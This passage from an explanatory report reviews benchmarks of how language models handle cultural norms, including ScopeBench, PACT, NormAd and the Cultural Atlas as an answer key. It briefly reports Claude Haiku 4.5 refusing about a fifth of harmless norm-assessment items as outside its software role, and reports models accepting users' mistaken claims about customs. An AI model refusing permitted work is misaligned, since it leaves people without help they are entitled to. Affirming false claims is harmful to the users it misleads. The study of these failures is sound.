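In another test, the researchers named no region and had the models choose among the regional answers to 79 questions, each of which had at least three different answers. For the gift to new parents, the options were jewellery, bangles, clothes and sweets, without region labels. When a model chose an answer that several regions shared, the researchers divided the credit among those regions.

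All eight models chose Central and North India more often than the roughly 20% expected by chance. They chose Central India between 24.7% and 28.8% of the time and North India between 22.4% and 26.1%. Most of the models chose West India least often, between 12.9% and 17.7% of the time. The models therefore seem to have a default norm within India, much as they do between countries.

The preference is weaker than the statistics make it seem. The researchers' significance test counted the 30 repetitions of each question as separate evidence, but repeating a question only shows how consistently a model answers it and doesn't test any new customs. GPT-5.2's preference for Central India amounts to about six extra questions out of 79.

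The models' preference for Central India's answers may not be entirely a mistake. The prompt asked for the most appropriate answer about Indian practices, so a model could reasonably choose the most widespread custom. Central India's answers overlap a good deal with those of the North and West, so choosing widespread customs would favour it. But the West's answers overlap with its neighbours' nearly as much, and the models chose the West's least, so this can't be the whole explanation.

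### Rules for one country and rules for everyone

A custom can also extend beyond the country it is known for. *SCOPEBENCH* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) tested 21 models on 3,323 norms. Of these, 2,348 are local norms from 49 countries, which the researchers gathered from residents and existing collections. The other 975 are norms they consider universal, such as the ban on torture, from sources that include human-rights treaties and codes of medical ethics.

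They define three errors:

| Error | What the model does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope inflation | Treats a local norm as binding on everyone | Everyone should take off their shoes indoors |
| Scope deflation | Treats a universal norm as local | Objecting to torture is a Swedish custom |
| Scope displacement | Assigns a local norm to the wrong country | A Kenyan greeting is Ugandan |

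In the simplest test, models judged whether a norm was universal or specific to a culture. They made few inflation errors, at most 7.6%. Deflation errors ranged from 0.2% for Llama 4 Scout to 70.0% for GPT-4.1, and were more common than inflation errors for 14 of the 21 models.

The researchers then asked about four countries, each in a separate question. For a local norm, these were the country it came from, a neighbour in the same part of the world, and two countries from other parts of the world. The model had to say whether the norm was "specifically tied" to that country's culture. Now inflation was the more common error for all 21 models, and deflation almost disappeared:

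| Model | Deflation, single label | Inflation, single label | Deflation, country by country | Inflation, country by country | Country of origin denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 70.0% | 3.4% | 0.2% | 10.7% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.8% | 4.2% | 0.1% | 10.1% | 55.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23.2% | 5.5% | 0.0% | 7.0% | 57.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.1% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 77.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.5% | 3.1% | 1.4% | 33.0% | 34.2% |

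Liang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the format of the question, but part of it comes from a change in what counts as inflation. With a single label, a model made an inflation error only if it labelled a local norm universal. When asked about each country separately, it made an inflation error if it answered yes for any country other than the norm's origin. A model that answered yes for a Kenyan greeting only in Kenya and Uganda would be counted with one that answered yes for every country. Deflation errors also became easy to avoid, since few models would answer that a ban on torture is specific to Peru.

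A model's error rates also depend on how readily it answers yes. A model that always answered no would make no inflation or deflation errors, but it would deny every custom's link to its country of origin. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest to this, with the lowest inflation rate and the most denials of the country of origin (77.6% of local norms). Llama 4 Maverick did nearly the reverse, so its 33.0% inflation rate doesn't show that it knows less about customs than Haiku does.

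When models named a wrong country, it was often a nearby one. GPT-5.4 answered yes for the neighbour on 7.6% of local norms, and for at least one of the two distant countries on 3.1%. All 21 models showed the same tendency. In a multiple-choice version, which showed the four countries together, every model again chose the neighbour more often when choices are counted per country. The researchers report that eight models did not follow this pattern, but they compared one neighbour with two distant countries combined. GPT-5.4, for instance, chose the neighbour for 11.2% of norms and the two distant countries for 11.7%, an average of less than 6% each. Human annotators who took the same test also confused neighbours more often than distant countries.

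### Chopsticks in a bowl of rice

Naming a neighbour is a mistake only if people there don't have the custom. The researchers' own example of a local norm is the rule against sticking chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice, which they assign to Chinese dining etiquette because the gesture recalls funeral rites.

People outside China also have a taboo against standing chopsticks upright in rice. Onishi's *Dining in Japan* lists it as one of two table rules that every visitor to Japan should know, because mourners there offer the dead a bowl of rice with chopsticks standing in it. In USC Digital Folklore Archives' *Korean Chopstick Etiquette*, a student born in Korea gives the same rule and explains that the chopsticks look like funeral incense. Tasting Table's *Why You Should Avoid Sticking Chopsticks In Rice At Restaurants* describes the funeral offering in China, Japan, Korea and Vietnam,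 and Tibajia's *Chopstick etiquette* (2025) names the same four places. These are brief popular accounts, and the student left Korea at the age of two, so they are weak evidence of how much people mind today.

ScopeBench defines East Asia as China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam, so the neighbour for a Chinese norm must be one of the other three. For this norm, "yes" would be correct for all three. It would also fit the wording of the prompt, which asks whether people in the country are expected to follow the norm while people in most other cultures are not. The scoring still counts "yes" as an error. A model could avoid the error by denying that the taboo exists in Japan, but that would be bad advice for a visitor.

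Liang and colleagues do not report how many of the 2,348 local norms have this problem. Their reviewers confirmed that each norm was local rather than universal, but that doesn't show which neighbouring countries share it, so the error rates for neighbours are best read as upper limits. Customs that stop at a border, like the Bulgarian head signs, would make a fairer test, but the answer key would have to list every country where a custom holds.

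The test also leaves out many of the hardest cases about manners. The researchers dropped 1,022 of 4,345 candidate norms because too few reviewers confirmed the proposed label. In a sample of these dropped norms, the borderline cases were concentrated in areas such as hospitality, respect for family and religious rules about food.

### Mistaken statements from a user

ScopeBench's last test imitates a conversation. GPT-5.5 wrote 5,671 statements that misstated the scope of a norm. Each model then had to say whether a statement was culturally accurate and explain why. GPT-5.5 judged the replies and labelled a reply harmful if the model accepted the statement or corrected it with more wrong information. These are the rates of harmful replies for some of the models:

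| Model | Local norm presented as universal | Local norm given to a neighbour | Universal norm presented as local | All statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 5.7% | 44.1% | 49.0% | 29.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.1% | 51.4% | 47.6% | 31.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.2% | 52.7% | 52.0% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.1% | 58.0% | 72.7% | 39.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% | 59.9% | 74.2% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.9% | 70.9% | 86.5% | 51.2% |

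Across 20 of the models, the overall rate ran from 29.0% to 51.2%. This range excludes Claude Haiku 4.5 because that model declined to assess about a fifth of the statements, often on the grounds that its job was to help with software.

The clearest result is the low rates in the first column, which mean that these models usually object when a user claims that everyone in the world must follow a local custom. That is encouraging, though a traveller is unlikely to state the mistake so plainly.

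The rates for neighbours are much less certain, because some of the statements were probably true. GPT-5.5 had to write each one as if a custom belonged to a neighbouring country. For the chopsticks rule, this could produce a warning not to stand chopsticks upright in Vietnam, and a model that agreed would count as harmful. The judge's prompt described every statement as inaccurate, so the judge could not be relied on to catch the true ones. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok-3 gave mostly the same verdicts on a sample, but they used the same prompt, so their agreement doesn't show whether the statements were wrong.

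The universal norms raise a similar problem. It is true that Norwegians consider torture wrong, and saying so misleads only if it implies that other people don't. Whether a model should object therefore depends on the exact wording. These norms also have little to do with etiquette.

Across all 21 models, accuracy at labelling norms was almost unrelated to results on this test (a correlation of 0.09). Six models labelled at least 97% of norms correctly, yet 40% to 42% of their replies here were harmful. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that classifies customs well will correct a user who misapplies one. But the mistakes in the answer key would also weaken the correlation.

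### When a person would rather not

Even where a custom applies, people sometimes ignore it. A guest may want to start eating while the food is hot, and the host may not mind. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (June 2026) describe PACT, a test in which a model must choose between a custom and a personal preference that conflicts with it. They took customs from two existing collections, had GPT-4o write a plausible preference for each, and varied the age, sex and country of the two people involved, which produced 318,720 versions. They treat neither choice as correct, so the results show how strictly a model enforces customs. Measuring its accuracy would require people's answers to the same questions.

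The models were mostly small open ones with about 4 to 8 billion parameters, but they also included GPT-5.4 mini. Their answers differed widely. Llama 3.1 8B allowed the preference in 34% of the scenarios from one collection and 45% from the other, while Mistral 7B allowed it in less than 1% of either. In a Korean scenario, someone offered a cigarette at a social dinner can smoke with the group or politely decline. Llama let the person decline in 97% of versions, Qwen3 4B in all, and Mistral in none.

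Models usually relaxed a custom when both people wanted it relaxed. In one of the collections, Llama allowed an exception 35% of the time when only the person acting wanted one, and 75% of the time when the other person did too. Mistral's answers hardly changed, so it upheld customs that neither person cared about.

The models were more permissive when the scene took place in a Western or Latin American country. Llama allowed preferences most often in Australia, Brazil, New Zealand, Canada and the United States, and least often in Bangladesh, South Sudan, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Saudi Arabia. This resembles a stereotype that people are free in some countries and bound by rules in others, but the scenarios also differed between countries. For example, an American scene may be about tipping and a Saudi one about a religious duty, which a sensible adviser would treat more strictly.

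The same data allow a fairer comparison, because each scenario appears with people from different countries. On average, models allowed the preference 12.2% of the time when the person acting came from the country where the scene took place, and up to 16.7% when the person was a foreigner. So the models make some allowance for outsiders, as many hosts would. Age and sex mattered less. Models allowed the preference about 1.4 percentage points more often for younger people than for older ones, and 0.8 points more often for women than for men.

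### Before and after assistant training

Developers often release both a base model and an instruction-tuned model, which is the base model after training as an assistant. Borah and colleagues compared the two versions of the open models. Assistant training made Llama much more willing to allow preferences and Qwen slightly more willing, but it made DeepSeek 7B and especially Mistral stricter.

Assistant training therefore has no single effect on how firmly a model enforces customs. The researchers looked for reasons in the developers' public descriptions of their training. Meta says it used human feedback to make Llama helpful and safe, which might lead a model to take people's wishes seriously. Mistral's description is much less detailed. The researchers offer this only as a possible explanation, since the descriptions don't reveal the training data or what the developers rewarded.

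### What people said about the same situations

To compare the models with people, the researchers put 63 of the scenarios to 200 participants from Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. For each scenario, participants said what they would do themselves and what most people in the situation would consider appropriate. The scene could take place in the participant's own country, a nearby one or a distant one. Agreement is the share of people who chose the more popular option, so it can't fall below 50%.

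| Where the scene took place | Would follow the custom | Considered the custom appropriate | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own country | 66.0% | 69.3% | 80–81% |
| Nearby country | 74.5% | 77.7% | 89–91% |
| Distant country | 79.3% | 73.9% | 88–89% |

People agreed least about their own country. About 19% disagreed with the majority there, roughly twice the share for nearby countries. People were also least likely to insist on a custom in their own country. A Brazilian knows which Brazilian customs people ignore, but may know only the rule for Nepal, and breaking a foreign rule feels riskier. Psychologists have long found that people see more variety in their own group than in others.

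This matters for tests that use outsiders as judges, as MC-SIGNS did for some countries. If PACT's participants are typical, outsiders judge more strictly than locals do and agree with one another more, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

The size of the gap is uncertain. Many of the published single-scenario results are percentages such as 20% or 83.3%, which suggests groups of only five or six people. In groups that small, chance tends to push up the majority's share, so a difference in group size between home and foreign scenarios could explain part of the gap.

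People also distinguished what they would do from what is proper. In a Brazilian scenario, a host offers coffee late in the day to someone who avoids caffeine at that hour. Of the Brazilians asked, 80% thought it was appropriate to accept, but only 20% would have accepted.

### Are the models stricter than people?

On what is appropriate, most of them were. Depending on their country, participants considered the personal preference appropriate in between 19% (India) and 41% (South Africa) of their answers. The models answered the same question about the same scenarios:

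| Model | Considered the preference appropriate | Would choose the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 3.4% | 11.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.5% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9.7% | 13.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.7% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 17.6% | 38.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 43.2% | 64.8% |

Five of the six models were stricter than the participants from any of the five countries. OLMo was more lenient than all of them.

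The second column doesn't fit this pattern. Participants would have followed their own preference in 23% to 42% of cases, and some models fell below that range while others fell above it. It is also unclear what it means to ask a model what it would do at a dinner party. A traveller is more likely to ask what is appropriate, and the models leaned towards the custom when asked that.

Some of the largest gaps were in very ordinary situations:

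| Situation | Personal preference | People who chose it | Average for the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bus in Argentina | Stay seated instead of offering the seat | 73% | 0% |
| Dinner at a home in Singapore | Arrive without a gift | 80% | 20% |
| Coffee with someone in Canada | Ask directly how busy they are | 100% | 20% |
| A market queue in Brazil, where a friend waves the person forward | Keep to the order of the queue | 83–100% | 0–20% |

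Borah and colleagues selected these cases to illustrate the mismatch, so they can't show how often it occurs. Some of the people were also judging a foreign country. Still, the Brazilian queue is a good example of national stereotyping. The scenario presents putting friendship before the order of the queue as the custom, and the models mostly applied it even to people who wanted to wait their turn.

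Indian and British participants followed their own preference equally often, in 23.9% of cases, and Americans did so in 22.9%, which gives little support to the idea that preferences count for more in the West. These figures combine scenes at home and abroad, so they describe the participants more than the customs of their countries.

The models were also poor at recognising which situations divide people. The researchers had each model answer as people of various countries, ages and sexes, and checked whether its answers varied more in the situations where human answers varied more. The highest correlation was 0.24, for GPT-5.4 mini. Telling a model whom to imitate did not reliably bring its choices closer to people's.

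The results for the smallest models call for some caution. Changing only the order of the options raised the share of cases in which OLMo would follow the custom from 42% to 88%. The main test randomised the order, which evens out this effect on average, but answers that depend so much on order can hardly reflect a stable judgement about manners. Versions of the open models with 24 to 70 billion parameters behaved much like the small ones, and Mistral's still allowed only 1.6% of preferences. These results don't show how the leading assistants of late 2026 would choose.

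PACT also forces a choice that people can often avoid. The Brazilian guest who doesn't want caffeine could accept the cup and leave most of it, or thank the host and ask for water. A good adviser might suggest either, but neither is among the options.

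## How do these errors differ from factual mistakes about a culture?

A guest who doesn't want coffee may have several acceptable ways to deal with the cup, but a question about a date usually has one right answer. Suppose a visitor to Ireland asks an assistant when Saint Patrick's Day is and whether a guest should refuse the first offer of tea. The holiday falls on 17 March, so if the assistant answers 18 March, it is wrong for everyone who asks.

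The question about tea is harder. A post on loraobrien.ie, an Irish writer's website, advises guests to refuse twice and accept the third time. IrishCentral, a news site popular with Irish Americans, tells them to eat whatever the host serves and not to refuse the biscuits. Both are partly joking, and their advice may not differ much, since a guest who refuses twice still ends up drinking the tea. *Irish Culture*, Scroope's profile in the online guide Cultural Atlas, covers punctuality, buying rounds and finishing one's plate but doesn't mention refusing an offer.

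The Irish state sets the dates of public holidays, so an official calendar can confirm the date of Saint Patrick's Day. Nobody has that authority over the etiquette of accepting tea. Irish people keep the custom going by following it and noticing when others don't, and a host can set it aside in her own kitchen by telling a guest to stop being polite and take the cup.

How to respond to an offer of tea in Ireland also depends on the setting. A grandmother at home may offer three times, while a colleague at work may ask only once. A source can show that many Irish people refuse at first, but not what a particular host expects. Looking things up therefore helps more with facts such as dates than with etiquette. Web search can even make a model's answers about people more stereotyped while making them more factually accurate.

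Mistakes about manners are also harder to discover. A visitor who turns up a day late for the parade learns that the assistant was wrong. A guest who takes the first cup may seem a little greedy, but a polite host won't mention it, so the guest may do the same in the next house. Even if the visit goes well, the guest may go home believing that Irish people never mean it when they refuse.

### True of many people, wrong for one host

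Suppose seven in ten Irish hosts repeat an offer of tea. "Irish hosts repeat their offers" is then a fair description of the country, but a guest who always declines the first offer, expecting a second, goes without tea in three houses out of ten. A larger survey would make the figure more precise, but it wouldn't show whether a particular host will ask again. Her age, her tone of voice or how well she knows the guest might help more. A guest who badly wants the tea may do better to accept at once, even though most hosts would ask again.

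A rule that is right for one kind of offer can also be wrong for another. In *Chinese Culture*, Scroope and Evason advise a guest who wants a second serving to refuse once before accepting, but say people may decline a gift two or three times. If an assistant applied the gift rule to food, the guest could refuse too many times and miss the second serving. In *Iraqi Culture*, Evason recommends protesting lightly at first, then accepting once the other person insists. A guest who follows that advice has to watch the host rather than count refusals.

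### Rules with an authority behind them

Some rules about conduct are closer to facts. Germany's criminal code bans the Nazi salute in public, with exceptions for purposes such as art and teaching. An assistant that told a tourist that giving the salute as a joke was legal there would be making a factual mistake about the law. The law doesn't settle every question of manners, since people may object to a gesture that the police would ignore.

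Fixed religious rules are similar. Islam forbids pork, and a religious text or scholar can confirm this. But whether a Muslim guest keeps the rule, or would turn down a sweet made with gelatine, depends on the guest. Even the date of a holiday can depend on which authority a person follows. Muslims in two countries, or at two mosques in one city, may celebrate Eid al-Fitr on different days because they rely on different sightings of the moon.

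Norms treated as universal don't always come from a legal text. Of the 975 norms in ScopeBench that Liang and colleagues consider universal, only 176 came from human-rights instruments, while 647 came from earlier safety and ethics benchmarks, which have no legal force. Reviewers also seem to have found it slightly easier to agree that a norm was local than that it was universal. They were unanimous about at least 98.6% of the local norms in every region, compared with 93% of the universal norms.

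### How NormAd turned etiquette into test questions

Researchers need a right answer to each question to score a model automatically, even when the question is about manners. Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024) built *NormAd*, an influential early test of this kind, from the etiquette pages of the Cultural Atlas. They used GPT-4 Turbo to turn the guide's rules into 2,633 short stories covering 75 countries. After each story, the model being tested had to say whether someone's behaviour was acceptable, answering "yes", "no" or "neutral".

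In an Egyptian example, Michael eats everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed it. The expected answer is "no". The researchers gave models three levels of context:

| Context | In the Egyptian example | Three best models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Egypt | 51–56% correct | not tested |
| Country and a general value | Egypt, and appreciation of the host's effort | 59–63% | 92% |
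| Specific rule | Leaving a little food shows appreciation | 71–88% | 96% |

The models date from 2023 and include GPT-4, which may have had an advantage because a version of it wrote the stories. The models did worst on gifts, where the rules cover details such as number and colour.

The human scores come from small groups. Two Indian graduate students answered the questions that included the rule. For the middle row, three students each from India, China and South Korea judged a total of 36 stories about their own countries. Their score of 92% is some evidence that people in those countries recognise the Atlas's rules, but it covers three of the 75 countries.

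Some of the rules became stricter when they were turned into test questions. Under the Egyptian rule, leaving a little food is correct, but finishing it isn't necessarily unacceptable. A host could prefer that Michael leave some food and still be pleased by his appetite.

The neutral stories have a different problem because some of the answers marked wrong may have been sensible. The researchers used a map that sorts countries into eight groups by history and values, and GPT-4 Turbo based each neutral story on rules from outside the country's own group. A "neutral" story is therefore meant to neither follow nor break a rule of the country in question. In a Mexican example, Alex offers some of his lunch to a friend who arrives unexpectedly, and the expected answer is "neutral". Many people, in Mexico or elsewhere, would answer "yes". Even when given the rule, the five best models got only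 42% of the neutral stories right, and Rao and colleagues suggest overconfidence as a possible cause. The two students scored 98% on these stories, but they also had the rule, so they could compare it with the story without judging anyone's manners.

Workers from the United States, Mexico and India checked a sample of 300 stories and on average endorsed 84% of what they checked. They were asked whether the rule matched the Atlas and whether the answer followed from the rule, but not whether people in the country behave that way. A correct answer in NormAd is therefore one that agrees with the Atlas.

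### Who wrote the answer key?

The Australian broadcaster SBS and two partner organisations created the Cultural Atlas in 2016 to help Australians understand people from other cultures. According to its *About* page, a profile covers the dominant culture and describes the kind of environment that a first-generation migrant probably knows. The page warns readers not to use a profile to predict how an individual will behave. NormAd comes close to using one this way when it asks whether Michael should have finished his dinner.

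Cultural Atlas has a more careful method than most travel blogs. According to its *Our Process* page, researchers interview community members, show them the draft and send it to outside experts before SBS gives final approval. Readers can send corrections after publication.

Rao and colleagues describe the interviews as global, but Cultural Atlas' *FAQ* describes the contributors as mostly based in Australia. The editors also chose the first countries to profile by the size of their migrant populations in Australia. If most migrants from a country belong to a religious minority, for example, the profile may give that religion extra attention. The Atlas also cautions that people who left decades ago may understand their country differently from those who live there now.

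A model can therefore match the guide and still misstate local practice. According to the current Chinese profile, leaving food on the plate used to show that the host had provided enough, but campaigns against waste have changed the custom. A test based on the older custom would mark a clean plate as wrong. Even after the Atlas's editors update a profile, a published benchmark stays the same until someone revises it. The Irish profile doesn't cover refusing tea, so a test built from it would have no question about that.

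Researchers still use the Atlas as an answer key. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) built 9,261 scenarios from it and measured how often three open models' answers agreed with its rules. The models agreed less often when they had to write their own advice than when they chose between two options. In one experiment, the researchers told the models the opposite of an Atlas rule, a claim that was wrong by the test's own standard. The models still gave the Atlas's answer in 15% to 48% of cases when the claim had no source, but in only 5% to 7.5% when the researchers credited it to a guide to local customs.

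The scoring assumes the Atlas is right, though. If a user accurately described a village custom that differed from the national profile, a model that believed them would lose points. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to resist false rules might dismiss people who describe their own community's customs.

Rules from the Atlas have also entered training data. In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to state the customs relevant to a situation. They used 610 rules from PACT, the test of customs against personal preferences, and PACT had taken some of those rules from NormAd. If developers both trained and tested a model on the Atlas, a higher score might show only that the model had learned the Atlas. Zhang and colleagues partly avoided this problem by also testing on datasets from other sources.

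### Six shortcuts in cultural benchmarks

*Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 cultural benchmarks and identifies six design choices that oversimplify culture. The counts below come from its table, which has 21 rows. The examples about tea are invented.

| Design choice | How it could affect a question about tea in Ireland | Benchmarks marked |
|---|---|---|
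| Relying on sources dominated by Western, urban internet users | The answer reflects what people post about tea | 20 |
| Treating a country as one culture | Dublin and rural Kerry get the same answer | 6 |
| Letting a few annotators represent a group | Three people's habits become Ireland's | 16 |
| Reducing moral judgements to survey scales or yes-or-no answers | "Refuse once, unless you're thirsty" isn't an option | 7 |
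| Assuming that people agree | A minority's custom counts as an error | 6 |
| Leaving out context | The question doesn't say who is offering | 4 |

The researchers picked the benchmarks by hand, so the counts don't show how common each shortcut is in the field. Several of them don't test manners. X-FACTR, for example, tests factual knowledge in 23 languages, and allowing only one right answer is much less of a problem for factual questions.

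The review is also unreliable on some details. It marks NormAd for assuming agreement on the grounds that majority votes determine the correct answers, but NormAd's answers come from the Atlas, and the votes only checked a sample. The criticism still applies, since each NormAd story has only one accepted answer. The review doesn't mark NormAd for treating countries as cultures, although the test has one set of rules for each country. The review's entry for "CulturalAtlas" refers to a separate dataset, not to the Australian guide.

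AlKhamissi and colleagues want researchers to work with social scientists and local communities, and to record disagreement instead of removing it. A question about tea could then have several accepted answers, with notes on who gave each one and why.

### Is a culture more than a list of facts?

Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) argue in *Culture is Not Trivia* that a longer list of customs would not be enough. They draw on sociocultural linguistics, which studies how people use language, clothes and gestures to show who they are. In this view, people create a culture as they interact, and the meaning of a word or gesture depends on who uses it and with whom.

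Datasets built from web text about customs usually pair a group with a belief or habit. For example, many people in the American Midwest call fizzy drinks "pop". That habit is a separate fact from its reputation as Midwestern, and people who write about Midwestern speech mostly record the reputation. A reputation can also outlast its cause. Pittsburgh is known as an unpretentious working-class city because of its industrial past, although many of its residents now work in health care or education.

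Zhou and colleagues conclude that researchers who collect such statements can learn only stereotypes, and will miss customs that nobody comments on. They add that stereotypes can still be useful because they grow out of real habits. The argument about missed customs also applies to the Atlas, because people asked to describe their customs will mention the ones they have noticed. It is weaker for text that isn't about customs, since a novelist who has a host offer tea three times may record the habit without meaning to.

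Many researchers accept part of this criticism. Zhou and colleagues read the limitations sections of 57 papers on language models and culture from 2022 to 2024. In 28% of them, the researchers wrote that their definition of a culture was too coarse to capture differences within a group.

Some local knowledge may not fit into an answer key. In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025), participants judging AI-generated pictures of South Asian life often sensed that something was wrong but struggled to explain it, and several could only refer to "a vibe". A host might find it just as hard to explain why a guest's refusal sounded insincere.

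Researchers can also test how models relate customs across countries. MBZUAI's *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026) describes a study of eight models across 170 countries and nine subjects, such as food, religion and currency. The researchers asked each model the same questions about every country and mapped which countries it treated as alike. All eight models treated food much like currency, as if each country had its own and shared little with its neighbours. The study didn't cover manners, but a similar test could show whether a model links the chopsticks taboo only to China or also to other countries that share it.

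### Why keep answer keys?

Without stable answers, developers can't tell whether a new model gives better advice than the old one. A guide based on interviews is also evidence about a country, even if it is incomplete, and people often agree about the kind of rule in it. In *Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents* (2024), annotators marked statements of national norms as correct, incorrect or unsure. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.86, compared with 0.39 for the offensiveness of gestures in MC-SIGNS. But they were judging whether a statement described a norm in the country, which is easier than judging whether a particular guest should follow it.

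Cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology, treats agreement as a sign of knowledge. Researchers ask a group the same questions and give more weight to people whose answers tend to match everyone else's. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) points out that the method assumes each question has a culturally correct answer. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024) uses a later version that allows for several such answers. The method also requires people to answer independently. If ten informants have read the same guidebook, their agreement adds little to what the guidebook contains.

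In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) applied the theory to survey questions about values in ten countries and to ten models' answers. On some subjects, the models matched the majority better than the average person did. Pothugunta and Lalor warn that this isn't better cultural knowledge. For religious values in five ethnically diverse countries, the models' combined answers matched the human consensus on every question, but the models agreed with one another more than people did. They would get full marks on a test with one right answer per question, because such a test wouldn't measure this difference.

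Local reviewers can improve an existing answer key. For NormViz, Yerukola and colleagues took some of their rules from NormAd but had people in each country label the pictures afresh. Only 3,272 of 8,456 candidate pairs passed the checks, though many may have failed because of poor images rather than bad rules. Annotators for *VideoNorms* (2025) reviewed draft descriptions of social norms in television shows. They changed 18% to 26% of the entries for American shows and 42% to 53% for Chinese ones. A draft answer key may need little correction for one country and a great deal for another, as with ArabPref's examples for Egypt and Somalia.

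Zhou and colleagues propose a narrower goal, localisation, in which developers first decide what a system is for and who will use it. For example, a shopping assistant should not buy food that breaks a customer's religious diet, and a tester can check this once the customer has explained the diet. A question about hospitality can be just as specific. If an Irish host offers tea for a third time, the guest should accept, according to both of the Irish websites.

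## Why do familiar rules crowd out local practice?

A language model learns about Irish tea from far more than two websites, and many of the people who wrote its training text may never have been guests in an Irish kitchen. Researchers have proposed several reasons why a model might repeat a well-known rule instead of describing what hosts and guests do, and each leads to a testable prediction.

| Explanation | Why the familiar rule wins | What should follow if this is right |
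|---|---|---|
| Frequency | More of the training text repeats it | Customs from much-discussed countries turn up in answers about other countries |
| Reporting bias | People write about what is striking and leave out what is ordinary | Models know prohibitions and oddities better than everyday behaviour |
| Default norm | The model starts from American habits, and the country's name doesn't move it far enough | Answers fit the United States best when the question names no country |
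| Deference | The model accepts a rule stated in the prompt even if it has learned otherwise | Hiding the stated rule from the model brings back the better answer |
| Raters and later training | Raters reward answers that sound familiar | The familiar rule becomes more common after training as an assistant |

### How often people repeat a rule

Suppose a model's training text contains 1,000 pages about nodding in Bulgaria. Foreigners wrote 900 of them, mostly by copying a few guidebooks, and all 900 give the rule that a nod means no. Bulgarians wrote the other 100, which explain that the meaning of a nod depends on the setting. After the words "In Bulgaria, a nod means", the model would learn to predict "no" about 90% of the time, even if only half the nods in Sofia mean no. If it always gives its most probable answer, every traveller who asks gets the guidebook rule, and the 100 Bulgarian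 pages have no effect on the answer.

The real balance could be even more uneven. Bulgarians have little reason to explain nodding to one another, and when they do, they write in Bulgarian and needn't name the country. A traveller's question in English more closely resembles the pages foreigners write. This would fit the finding that models handled taarof better in Persian, but local languages don't always help. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (*The Alignment Veto*, 2025) asked 26 models survey questions about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Nearly all the models were less accurate in Arabic, Persian or Turkish than in English.

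Most developers keep their training text private, which makes it hard to check where a model's answer came from. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) therefore used OLMo-7B, a small model whose training text anyone can search. They gave it openings such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat" and collected 300 endings for each of 110 cultures. They did the same for what the neighbour was probably wearing.

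Their method, MEMOED, looks for training documents that link a food or garment to a culture. In most cases, the two must appear within 2,048 tokens of each other, the most text OLMo-7B can process at once, and the document must mention that culture at least as often as all the others combined. MEMOED then calculates these documents' share of all those that mention the item. If one culture's share is far above the rest, the researchers count the item as memorised for that culture. Biryani met this test for India, but roast turkey didn't meet it for any culture.

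| | Food | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Different items the model named | 2,370 | 1,002 |
| Share of those items that it had memorised for some culture | 46% | 26% |
| Share of all answers that named a memorised item for its own culture | 4% | 1% |
| Share of all answers that named a generic item, such as rice or jeans | 79% | 91% |
| Share of all answers that named an item memorised for another culture | 11% | 4% |

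The 46% and 26% count each item once, however often the model named it. OLMo-7B had learned to link nearly half of the foods to a particular culture, but it seldom named them. It mostly named items that came up for at least half of the 110 cultures. Almost all the generic clothes appeared at least 1,000 times as often in the training text as the memorised ones.

Li and colleagues consider the generic answers undesirable because they are uninformative. These answers may still be good predictions, since a Japanese neighbour is more likely to be wearing jeans than a kimono. The memorised items included the business suit for Japan as well as national emblems, so the training text does record some ordinary habits.

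The model had also memorised more foods for cultures mentioned in more documents (a correlation of 0.67). The more documents there were about a culture's food or clothing, the more often the model attributed those items to other cultures (0.72 for food and 0.76 for clothing). For example, it attributed the Japanese kimono to South Koreans. Some of these attributions were correct, such as biryani for Pakistanis, who do eat it, so the rates overstate the model's errors. ScopeBench similarly overstates errors when it assigns the chopsticks taboo to China alone.

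These results cover food and clothing in one small model, so extending them to manners is an inference. Manners are also harder to search for, because a program can look for the word "kimono" but a guest's second refusal has no name. Li and colleagues also didn't retrain the model without certain documents, which would have shown more directly that the documents caused the answers.

More text about a country may not help if outsiders wrote it. In *InsideOut*, Wan, Chen and Chang (2025) had five models write scripts in which a reporter interviews local people in one of ten countries. An LLM judge decided whether the reporter sounded like an insider or an outsider. Depending on the model, the reporter sounded like an outsider in 5% to 21% of the scripts set in the United States and 73% to 94% of those set in Papua New Guinea.

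The researchers tested whether the models lacked information by adding relevant documents from Wikipedia or Reddit to GPT-4o's prompts. The bias didn't shrink, so a shortage of facts in the prompt was apparently not the problem. But Wikipedia's contributors write for readers who don't know a place, so their articles were unlikely to give the model a local's point of view. Instructions about fair interviewing narrowed the gap between countries, but partly by making the American scripts sound like an outsider's work too. The share of GPT-4o's scripts that sounded like an outsider's rose from 0% to 49% for the United States and from 81% to 100% for Papua New Guinea.

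### What people don't write down

Travel writers repeat some customs and never mention others, and how common a custom is doesn't fully explain why. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) compares how often people write about things with how often those things happen. In about a trillion words of web text, "was late" appeared 15 times as often as "was on time", and "murdered" nearly four times as often as "breathed". Plane crashes came up more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although motorcycles crashed about 650 times as often per mile travelled in the United States in 2006.

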